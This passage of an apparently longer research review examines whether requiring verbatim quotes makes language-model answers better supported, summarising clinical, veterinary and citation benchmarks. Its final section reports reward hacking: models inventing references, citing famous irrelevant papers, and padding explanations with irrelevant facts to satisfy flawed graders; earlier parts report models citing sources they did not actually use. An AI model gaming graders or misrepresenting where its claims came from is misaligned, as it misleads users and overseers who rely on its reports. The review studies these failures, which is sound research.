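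Those gains are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-4 returned no genuine quote for 121 of the 300 trial reports, and Elbakian and Carton's counts show that they calculated its accuracy with quotes on only the other 179. Its accuracy without quotes seems to cover nearly all 300. If the reports GPT-4 failed to quote were also harder, leaving them out would raise the score even if the answers were no better. Gemini failed to quote only once on the health questions, so its result there avoids this problem, but a gain of 3.2 points on 300 questions could be chance.

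Quoting before answering, as Petri's judge does, did not generally help. GPT-4 was more accurate on four of the five datasets when it answered first and quoted afterwards, and Gemini showed no significant difference.

Elbakian and Carton also asked whether wrong answers came from missing the evidence or from misunderstanding it. They compared each model's quotes with the evidence people had marked, then gave the model that marked evidence and asked again. The pattern varied by task:

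- **Reading comprehension.** GPT-4 gave 41 wrong answers. In 26 of them it had found much of the right evidence, and in 17 of those 26 it was still wrong when the researchers supplied the evidence.
- **Health questions.** GPT-4 gave 55 wrong answers and had missed much of the evidence in 44 of them. Supplying it corrected 40 of the 44.

A quote check passes both kinds of wrong answer as long as the quotes are genuine. A reader is more likely to catch the first kind, because the sentence that contradicts the answer may be displayed beside it. In the second kind, the sentence that matters is elsewhere in the document.

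### Good evidence helps, but models must find it

Models answer much more accurately when someone else chooses the quotes. GPT-4 answered 73.3% of the health questions correctly without quotes, 78.3% when it had to find its own, and 94.7% when given the evidence people had marked. *LLMQuoter* (2025) reports a similar effect. Replacing the full text with the correct quotes raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 75.8% to 88.5%, and a much smaller model's from 24.4% to 62.2%.

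Extracts that a model chooses can instead make answers and citations worse. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of answering questions with citations on five small open models and four datasets. One method replaced the retrieved passages with verbatim extracts. Compared with supplying the full passages, this lowered every model's average correctness score by 0.8 to 6.3 points and its average citation score by 2.9 to 9.5 points. The extracts presumably left out information that the models needed.

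Qian and colleagues' own system keeps the full passages and adds a separate step for selecting evidence. The model drafts an answer, searches each passage for useful evidence, and then combines the draft with that evidence. An entailment model removes statements that the passages do not support. The researchers tested the system with one part removed at a time, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a set of ambiguous factual questions.

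| Version | Correct answers | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without evidence selection | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| Without the entailment check | 41.6 | 68.9 |

Selecting evidence mainly improved the answers, while checking support mainly improved the citations. Neither result directly concerns verbatim quotes, because the model writes the "evidence" in its own words. The citation score may overstate how much the check helps, because the check uses an entailment model and researchers usually compute such scores with one too.

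*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule closer to the one a research agent would follow. It required two small open models to put a document identifier and a verbatim quote after every claim, and compared the results with answers that had no citations. On biomedical questions, scores rose for every question type. The score for short factual answers rose from 36.7 without citations to 42.2 with prompted quotes, and to 52.6 when software replaced inexact quotes with the closest matching passage. Results were mixed on questions from a wider range of fields.

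This is the most favourable evidence for the requirement, but the comparison has problems. Without citations, the models scored 38.6 on biomedical yes/no questions, which is normally worse than random guessing, so something other than the lack of quotes was probably wrong with those answers. Most of the other scores measure how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so they may reward copied wording even when the content is no better.

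Strict enforcement also led to refusals. When an output broke the required format, the software made the model start again, up to three times, and then returned a refusal. On one dataset this happened for around 40% of questions. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that the documents often contained no explicit sentence for the model to quote. When that is so, a strict rule blocks sound inferences as well as invented ones.

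### How exactly models quote when nobody insists

Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, studied models that draft education plans for children with special needs. Each plan lists the parent's concerns, with a field for the parent's own words. The instruction asked for concerns drawn from those words but did not say that the quotes must be exact. On ten synthetic interviews, the share of exact quotes varied greatly:

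| Model | Exact quotes | Verbatim rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |

Ignoring punctuation raised the rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini to 59.4% each, so around four in ten of their quotes differed in wording. These quotes may not be invented, since a model may tidy up a parent's hesitant speech, as some human interviewers do. But readers will assume that the parent said exactly what appears in quotation marks.

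Windisch and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, and 97% of its quotes were exact. The tasks differed in language and source material, and Chen and Ou's sample is small, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that requiring exact words greatly reduces altered quotes, even if it does much less for support. Training can have a similar effect. After Chen and Ou trained a small model on 582 examples, its verbatim rate rose from 25% to 81%.

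### Whether a quote shows where a claim came from

A model may produce a claim from memory and then find a genuine, relevant quote to attach to it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced the model in producing it.

A 2024 experiment tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so adding it gave the model no good reason to cite a document. Command R+ still cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. These higher figures are harder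 to interpret, because a relevant document may contain some real support. The test was also designed to provoke this behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is in normal use.

Abbas and colleagues tried to measure that with the substitution test in *Cited but Unused*. Software picked a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles. If the model still gave the original number when asked again, the test counted the claim as coming from memory.

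For example, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model repeated that date. The same model gave the correct year for the start of the Seljuk Empire, 1037, even though the passages gave 1866, but it still cited two of them.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
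| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

These rates depend on how implausible the false number is. Most of the edits moved a date by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. So some of what the test counts as reliance on memory is sensible rejection of an absurd date, and the smaller shifts probably give the better estimate. Some of the rates were also roughly twice as high in an early version of the test, which left the original number in the passage titles, where the models could still read it.

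The models relied on memory more often for claims they could also produce without any passages. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 13.2% of these claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the others. A research agent can draw less on memory when writing about last week's events, so after-the-fact citation may be more common in reports on familiar subjects.

Entailment models did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from claims that came from the passages. The edited passages contradicted the remembered claims, and the entailment models missed the contradiction. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check has nothing to detect. That explanation fits ordinary use, but not this experiment. Checking whether the cited passage contained the claimed number would have caught the remembered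 claims. The number appeared in the cited passage for none of the 35 remembered claims, but for 96.5% of the claims that came from the passages.

A strict quote requirement could therefore have helped in this experiment, because the model could not have found a genuine quote containing the number it remembered. In normal use, the model's memory often matches the source, so it can find a genuine quote even for a claim it recalled from memory. The requirement can expose a remembered claim only when the claim differs from the source.

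Other work also finds a gap between what models cite and what they use. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internals of an 8-billion-parameter model as it answered the same questions with relevant and irrelevant documents. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, the paper found that shallow rules of thumb drive the citations, in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered whether two film directors had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. Removing one of those documents had little effect on the output, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations.

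Fact-checking models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how much they depend on the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that included examples with the evidence removed. Accuracy was fairly stable, but on one dataset a score for dependence on the evidence was 10.75 with ordinary training and 99.06 with the added examples.

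A claim's origin matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether a source supports it, because a good quote is still evidence if the model found it after making the claim. Origin matters more when sources disagree, because a model that has already settled on an answer may quote the one source that supports it and ignore the rest.

### From short tasks to research reports

No published experiment appears to have run the same research agent on the open web with and without a verbatim quote requirement. The closest comparisons test other kinds of checks. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) removed the component that checks the work of an agent's other components. The agent then finished only 68 of 100 reports, and the citations in those reports were substantially less valid. *RhinoInsight* (2025) found that a module for auditing evidence improved an agent's overall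 scores, but did not measure quotes. Both results suggest that checking helps, but neither shows what a quote requirement would add.

The short tasks leave out much of what an agent does. In Windisch and colleagues' study, the model chose from a fixed set of labels, whereas an agent chooses its own claims. When a quote fails, an agent can narrow the claim to what the source supports, which would be a benefit. It could also fill its report with minor points that are easy to quote. A test with fixed labels cannot detect either behavior.

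Windisch and colleagues also gave the models a single abstract for each question, so the models could not cherry-pick among sources. An agent may read dozens of pages and quote six. Its reports are also longer, so small error rates produce more errors per report. At the rates in their study, a report with 100 quotes would contain one to four that fail the quote check, which software could remove, and 21 to 52 that do not support their claims, which software could not reliably identify.

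## Benchmarks of whether quotes exist and support the claim

In these benchmarks, models write answers containing many claims, and researchers count how many claims have genuine quotes that are sufficient to support them. The benchmarks have no comparison condition without quotes, so they can't show whether a quote requirement reduces errors, but they do show which errors remain when models try to follow one.

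### A clinical benchmark in five stages

*Verifiable by Construction* gives the fullest account of where claims fail. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines, which cover heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss a decision with a patient.

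Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picked the guideline sections relevant to each question, usually about four. Zhang and colleagues ran this search once and gave all fourteen models the same sections, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. Each model had to either answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after every claim, or reply that the guidelines gave no guidance.

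The evaluation then had five stages:

1. **Claim.** Software splits the answer into sentences, and a model keeps those that make a checkable clinical statement.
2. **Citation.** The claim must have a quote attached. Each quote counts only for the nearest claim before it.
3. **Verbatim quote.** At least one attached quote must pass the quote check, which allows for formatting differences and ellipses.
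4. **Partial support.** An LLM judge reads the question, the claim and its genuine quotes, and must find that the quotes support at least one point of the claim.
5. **Full support.** The judge must find that the quotes support every point.

The main metric is the certified claim rate:

certified claim rate = claims fully supported by genuine quotes ÷ all claims

Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them (98.0%) had at least one genuine quote. The judge found 244 claims fully supported, so the certified claim rate was 37.1% (244 ÷ 658). The strict claim support rate, which leaves out claims without a genuine quote, was 37.8% (244 ÷ 645).

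The table gives the share of each model's claims that remained after each stage, for eight of the fourteen models.

| Model | Claims | Any quote | Genuine quote | At least partial support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
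| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Among the stronger models, the pass rate on the verbatim quote check is almost no guide to how well the quotes support the claims. All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotes passed, compared with 97.4% of GPT-5.4's, but GPT-5.4 fully supported twice as large a share of its claims.

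Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 345 claims, 87 had no quote and another 63 had only quotes that failed the check. About 31% of all its quotes failed. Its score also reflects a failure to follow the format, because Haiku often wrote quoted text into its own sentences, leaving too little of its own wording for the filter to count them as claims. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotes at the end of the answer, where they counted only for the last claim. If each quote could count for up to five claims, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with a genuine quote would rise from 36.3% to 63.2%.

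### What the quotes left out

Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had a genuine quote. The judge found 55% of these fully supported, 43% partly supported and just under 2% not supported at all. Only two claims contradicted their quotes.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the 3,145 partly supported and unsupported claims into four kinds of shortfall:

- **Unsupported addition (87%).** The claim includes a point that is missing from the quote. GLM 5.2, for example, wrote that high-intensity statins can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, and gave the doses for two drugs. Its quote established that the two drugs are preferred for high-risk patients, but contained neither the doses nor the 50%.
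- **Inflated strength (9%).** For example, "may consider" becomes "should".
- **Inflated scope (4%).** Advice for one group of patients becomes advice for everyone.
- **Association turned into cause (0.4%).** The quote reports only that two things occur together.

The last three kinds are overstatements, which affected 6% of the claims with genuine quotes. They are arguably worse than additions because they change what the guideline advises. They are also easier to catch because the reader can compare the claim with the weaker wording in the quote, whereas an added detail has no counterpart there.

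### Missing from the quote or missing from the source

An unsupported addition may be an invention, something the model remembered from training, or a fact from the guideline that the model failed to quote. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery test on the partly supported claims with additions. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash each claim and all the sections the answering model had read, and asked it to copy out the missing evidence. A quote check then confirmed that the copied words were in the sections.

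For Opus 5, the test found evidence for 316 of 345 such claims. Adding these to the 244 fully supported claims gives 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The published counts account for all of Opus 5's claims:

| Outcome for Claude Opus 5 | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The quotes fully support the claim | 244 | 37.1% |
| The missing detail was in the sections | 316 | 48.0% |
| The test did not find the missing detail | 29 | 4.4% |
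| The claim overstates its quote | 54 | 8.2% |
| The quote supports no part of the claim | 2 | 0.3% |
| The claim has no genuine quote | 13 | 2.0% |

The other models show the same pattern. The test found evidence for 94% of the 2,607 claims it covered, including at least 87% of those from each model. It did not cover the 118 claims whose quotes gave no support. Those 118 claims and the 154 for which the test found no evidence make up about 4% of the claims with genuine quotes. Invented details are most likely to be among them, although the test may have missed some evidence.

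The recovery figures are probably somewhat too high, because DeepSeek V4 Flash itself judged whether the passage it had copied was sufficient, and the software confirmed only that the words existed. When the same model wrote answers in the main experiment, its quotes fully supported only 60.5% of the claims they accompanied. The recovery test was easier, since the model had to find evidence for only a single claim, but the human annotators did not check the passages it found.

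Finding the evidence in the sections also does not prove that the answering model took the detail from there and not from memory.

### Asking for fuller quotes

The original prompt asked for a "SHORT" passage, which may have led some models to leave out evidence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one change to the prompt, asking for a passage that supported every point of the claim. On average, quotes became 27% longer and the strict claim support rate rose by 11.3 percentage points.

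| Model | Certified claim rate, short quote | Certified claim rate, quote for every point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.2% | 8.3% |

Part of the gain may be chance. Zhang and colleagues ran the original prompt three times, and Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. The published comparison uses the first run, which scored lowest. Opus 5's gain is about 17 points over that run but about 13 over the three-run average of 41.2%. GPT-5.4's gain similarly falls from about 13 points to 10.

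The new prompt barely affected copying for most models, but the share of GPT-4.1 mini's claims with genuine quotes fell from 36.3% to 21.1%. With the new prompt, Opus 5 improved by about a third as much as the recovery test suggested was possible. Nearly half of its claims still weren't fully supported, even though the instruction now asked for full support.

### Objections to the clinical benchmark

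**The questions are synthetic.** Two clinical professionals reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions generated with the same prompts. One approved all 135, and the other approved 130 and suggested rewording five. This suggests the questions are reasonable, but not that they resemble what clinicians usually ask.

**The conditions were favourable.** Every question came from a passage in the guidelines, so an answer always existed, and the search usually found that passage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a best case and that models could do worse when the evidence is absent. Research agents often have to handle questions where the evidence is absent, and they have far more text to search.

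DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the fourteen models tested, but it also filtered the claims, judged whether they were supported, and ran the recovery test. Zhang and colleagues therefore had two other models repeat the judging. The table gives strict claim support rates.

| Model judged | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | GPT-5 mini as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
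| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5% | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |

Grok 4.3 was stricter with every model, but the large gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 remained under all three judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash received its highest score when it judged itself, but Gemini 3.6 Flash's score fell even more under the other two judges, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. DeepSeek V4 Flash alone carried out the filtering and the recovery test, so the extra judges do not provide a check on those steps.

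Two of the paper's authors also labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91.4% of the claims and the other on 88.6%. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other considered five fully supported. The judge was slightly too strict, perhaps because it was instructed to choose the less favourable verdict when uncertain. If it misjudged the same share of Opus 5's partly supported claims, that model's certified claim rate would be about 46% instead of 37.1%.

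**Long sentences are harder to support.** A sentence with five facts fails if the quotes omit one of them, so models that write longer sentences are at a disadvantage. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 also did worse on sentences of similar length:

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
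| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

If Opus 5 had written the same mix of sentence lengths as GPT-5.4 but kept its own support rate in each length band, its overall support rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 44.5%. By this measure, sentence length explains only about a sixth of the gap between the two models.

How much a claim asserts still matters. In the plant and animal project described earlier, Wang had a model extract single values, such as how much light a plant needs. He judged that the quote supported the value in all 100 cases he sampled, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 96.3%. The quotes averaged only 17 characters, mostly Chinese, but each had to support only one fact. The model could also leave a value blank, and did so for 37% of possible entries. Wang was checking his own data, so the result needs independent confirmation,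 but it suggests that splitting a report into simpler claims would make them easier to support fully.

### Quotes from whole research articles

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys et al., 2026) tested quotes under conditions closer to those of a research agent. It used 67 paraphrased questions from the records of a question-answering service for vets. A search found up to ten research articles for each question, and six models wrote long answers with an average of 31.5 quotes. Each quote needed a source identifier and line numbers.

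Software first looked for each quote on the cited lines, then searched the whole source, allowing for ellipses. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the remaining quotes into those with only formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The table's last four columns add up to 100%.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Found anywhere, allowing ellipses | Formatting differences | Faithful paraphrase | Remainder, mostly fabricated |
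|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 84.4% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 95.2% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 59.5% | 2.7% | 23.3% | 14.5% |

A failed quote check is poor evidence of fabrication. The strict test rejected 19.8% of GPT-5.4's quotes, largely because the model often used ellipses, and only about one in 28 of the rejected quotes was fabricated. Deleting every claim with a failed quote would remove many well-supported claims. Having the model try again, or finding the nearest passage in the source, would preserve more of them.

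The paraphrases are still altered quotes, and the line between paraphrase and fabrication is uncertain. Kartáč and colleagues sorted 100 of the unmatched quotes by hand and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had categorized 89 correctly. Misclassification may explain the small differences between the best models, but not Mistral Small 4's high rate.

Kartáč and colleagues next tested support, using only passages whose quotes the software had found. They split these passages into 4,068 small claims, and three annotators, who were vets, veterinary students or recent graduates, judged each one. On average, the annotators considered almost half of the claims unsupported by the quotes. Zhang and colleagues' judge could fail a long sentence because of one missing detail, but here each detail counted separately, so the lack of support is not confined to sentences with many details. The annotators' agreement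 score was 0.623, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The annotators were generally stricter than the judge models. Gemini 3.6 Flash came closest to the annotators, but four of the open models rejected only around 20% of the claims. A developer who relied on one of those four would greatly overestimate how well the quotes support the answers.

Kartáč and colleagues also weight claims by potential harm, because a simple count treats an unsupported drug dose and an unsupported abbreviation as equally serious. They rate each claim's harm *h* from 1 to 5, according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, and weight the claim by *h* to the power 2.426. An unsupported claim with the highest rating therefore counts about 50 times as much as one with the lowest.

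### Why small models misquote

Small models misquote far more often, even when the source is very short. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) tested whether open models could copy out the phrases in a sentence that expressed emotion. A software search that ignored capitals and punctuation failed to find 16.3% of the phrases from Phi-4 Mini in the source sentences, 15.2% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 12.3% of those from Llama 3.2 3B.

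Sampath and colleagues also tested copying on its own by asking the models to reproduce passages of up to ten sentences. Llama 3.1 8B got every passage exactly right, Llama 3.2 3B got 99% right, and Phi-4 Mini got 71% right. For the two Llama models, the difficulty in the main task seems to lie in choosing the words and copying them at the same time. The source text may also explain part of the difference, since the copying test used simple invented sentences and the main task used transcripts of real speech. The task involved no claims, so it provides evidence about copying but not about whether quotes support claims.

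In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined copying errors in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the first of the two main types they describe, the model replaces a correct word with a plausible alternative partway through the passage. In the second, it copies correctly but continues past where it should have stopped. A quote check catches only the first type, because the extra words in the second are also in the source.

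Both types tend to occur when the model's top candidates for the next token have nearly equal scores. The team built a component that adjusts those scores, and it increased the number of exact copies by about 35% without retraining the models. Since larger models already copy well, the component would mainly help developers who need a small or cheap model.

Yeginbergen and colleagues found that the two small models they tested were much better at citing the right document than at finding the exact words in it that supported the claim.

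### Fabrication and insufficient quotation

In the stronger models, genuine quotes that don't fully support the claim are now far more common than fabricated ones. In the veterinary benchmark, five of the six models each fabricated at most 2% of their quotes. In the clinical benchmark, eleven of the fourteen models quoted verbatim at least 94.5% of the time, and many of the failures were probably altered quotes. Yet among claims with genuine quotes, more than 40% in the clinical benchmark and almost half in the veterinary one lacked full support. These results are consistent with what Windisch and colleagues found when they required quotes for labels on cancer trials.

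Ordinary citations can also be real without fully supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, reports that nearly all citations from three models led to real publications. Of 4,649 real citations, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. The equivalent share for quotes in the clinical benchmark was under 2%. The use of quotes may not explain this difference, because the clinical models received a few relevant sections, while the questions in *OpenBioRQ* have no settled answers.

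To fix an insufficient quote, the model has to quote more of the source or claim less. The recovery test suggests that quoting more would usually work, because the missing words were nearly always in text the model had already read.

Neither benchmark tests for quotes taken out of context. The clinical judge did not see the rest of the guideline section, and the veterinary annotators saw only the excerpts and titles of the sources.

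## What models learn when citing is rewarded

During training, developers can also reward a model for citing its sources. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, an ordinary program or an LLM judge. If the grader misses a shortcut that raises the score, the model tends to learn that shortcut. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the training measure but does worse at what the measure is meant to track.

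Suppose a grader gives one point for every source an answer cites, without opening any of them. An answer with two real references scores 2. Adding three invented references raises the score to 5, and inventing them is easy because the model doesn't have to find or remember anything. Human raters who don't open the sources can also reward invented references, since readers tend to prefer answers with more citations.

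### Invented references before and after training

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The models answered from memory, with no source text, so the study concerns invented references and not quotes.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. A third of the questions in each domain concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct reference at all. Twelve models answered them: three families, each at four stages of training. Every model saw each question with four different prompts:

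- a neutral prompt
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing
- a request for a thorough answer of similar length to the cited one, with no mention of sources

This produced 43,200 answers. Software looked up the references in scholarly and legal databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed the ones the software could not confirm. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference.

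| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (before post-training) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Base models seldom cited anything, so the fall among them is not a sign of honesty. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a reference in 5.3% of its answers, and the final version did so in 76.3%. Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that invented more references when asked for citations. The difference across all fifteen models was 41.5 points, and nearly all of it came from the rise in post-trained models.

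Answer length alone doesn't explain why more answers contained invented references when models were asked for citations. With a length-matched prompt that didn't ask for citations, post-trained models invented references in 45.5% of answers, 28.4 points less than when asked for them. The gap was 12.6 points under Naboulsi's preregistered checking procedure, which accepted every reference the databases appeared to confirm. The number of references explains part of the difference, because models cited more works per answer when asked for citations, and one invented reference was enough to count against an answer.

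Naboulsi had also registered a prediction that if models invent references because training rewards it, the increase would be steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. The rate for obscure works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it did not rise significantly faster than the rate for well-known works. With the original twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated increase was slightly less steep for obscure works than for well-known ones.

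The timing also counts against a simple reward-hacking explanation. Most of the rise had already occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward.

Naboulsi trained a simple preference model, which predicts the better of two answers, to see what a careless grader would favour. Its only inputs were the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. It rated the final OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that fell to 51.6%, and almost all of those pairs were ties, so the preference model was rewarding quantity. This shows that a plausible grader could favour invented references, but not that the graders used to train these models did.

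On whether fake citations are reward hacking, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could explain the same results, since a model trained to do what users ask may supply two references even if it knows of none. Determining which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training. The exact fabrication rates are also uncertain, because about a fifth of the references flagged as fabricated by the checking procedure were real, and Naboulsi alone labelled the references used to test the procedure.

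Across all twelve models, 31.9% of answers contained a reference when the prompt allowed uncertainty, compared with 67.7% when the prompt was neutral.

### Paying only for references that exist

The obvious remedy is for the grader to look up each reference. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford student project, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B this way. A program searched two scholarly databases and calculated the reward *R*:

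R = (real references − 2 × invented references) ÷ all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. If two of eight references were real and every sentence had a citation, the reward was (2 − 12) ÷ 8 = −1.25.

After 750 training steps, the share of invented references on 40 medical questions had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%. The model produced 287 verified references, up from 168, while the total number of references per answer barely changed. The improvement was modest, since a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family invented only 68.5% of its references without this training. By the end of training, the smaller model's rate had risen again to 79.7%.

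The reward also changed what the model cited. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers about cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Those papers were more likely to be in the databases, but they didn't answer the question.

The share of references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that links to a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. The checker penalised a DOI that led to the wrong paper, so leaving the DOI out was safer. Goyal describes this as more careful citing, which is fair because many of the DOIs were false, but readers lose the easiest way to check a reference.

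Goyal looked for six signs of gaming, including repeated references and sentences crowded with citations, and concluded that the improvement was genuine. The formula can still be gamed. If *v* is the share of references that are real, its first term simplifies to 3*v* − 2, which depends on neither relevance nor quantity. A model could get the maximum score of 1 by citing the same famous, irrelevant paper after every sentence. The trained model did not do this, but it moved closer to it by citing famous papers more often.

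A reward for quotes that pass the quote check would have the same weakness, because a genuine but irrelevant sentence would earn full marks.

### Padding that a support check cannot see

A grader that checks whether a quotation supports the claim would reject the irrelevant sentence, but a model can exploit that check too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a task where software can calculate the right answer exactly. A security policy allows or blocks a request according to ten facts, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The model must explain the decision by citing the facts that determined it. The task resembles citing evidence, but uses facts and policy rules in place of quotations.

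The true score is an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of cited facts that are relevant, with recall, which measures whether the explanation includes a complete set of reasons. The flawed checker tests only whether the cited facts are sufficient to determine the decision. Adding a fact can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so citing more facts can only help a model that isn't sure which ones matter.

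In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight facts about a blocked email, three of which were relevant. The table compares that answer with one that cites only those three.

| | Three relevant facts | The same three plus five irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3 ÷ 3 = 1 | 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| True score (F1) | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Flawed checker's score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

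Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this checker for 150 steps. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training the same model on the true score instead raised it to 0.871, averaged over two runs. A checker that measured only recall failed in the same way, with a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

The number of facts cited per answer rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The answers also became slightly shorter, so a limit on length would not have prevented the padding.

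The effect was more consistent in direction than in size. In the original runs, the model trained on the flawed checker scored about 0.22 lower than the one trained on the true score. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the gap was always positive but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and three of the ten gaps were small enough to be chance. None of the explanations Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the smaller gaps. They also trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters. The results give good reason to expect padding under such a reward, but they can't be used to predict how much it would harm a research agent's performance.

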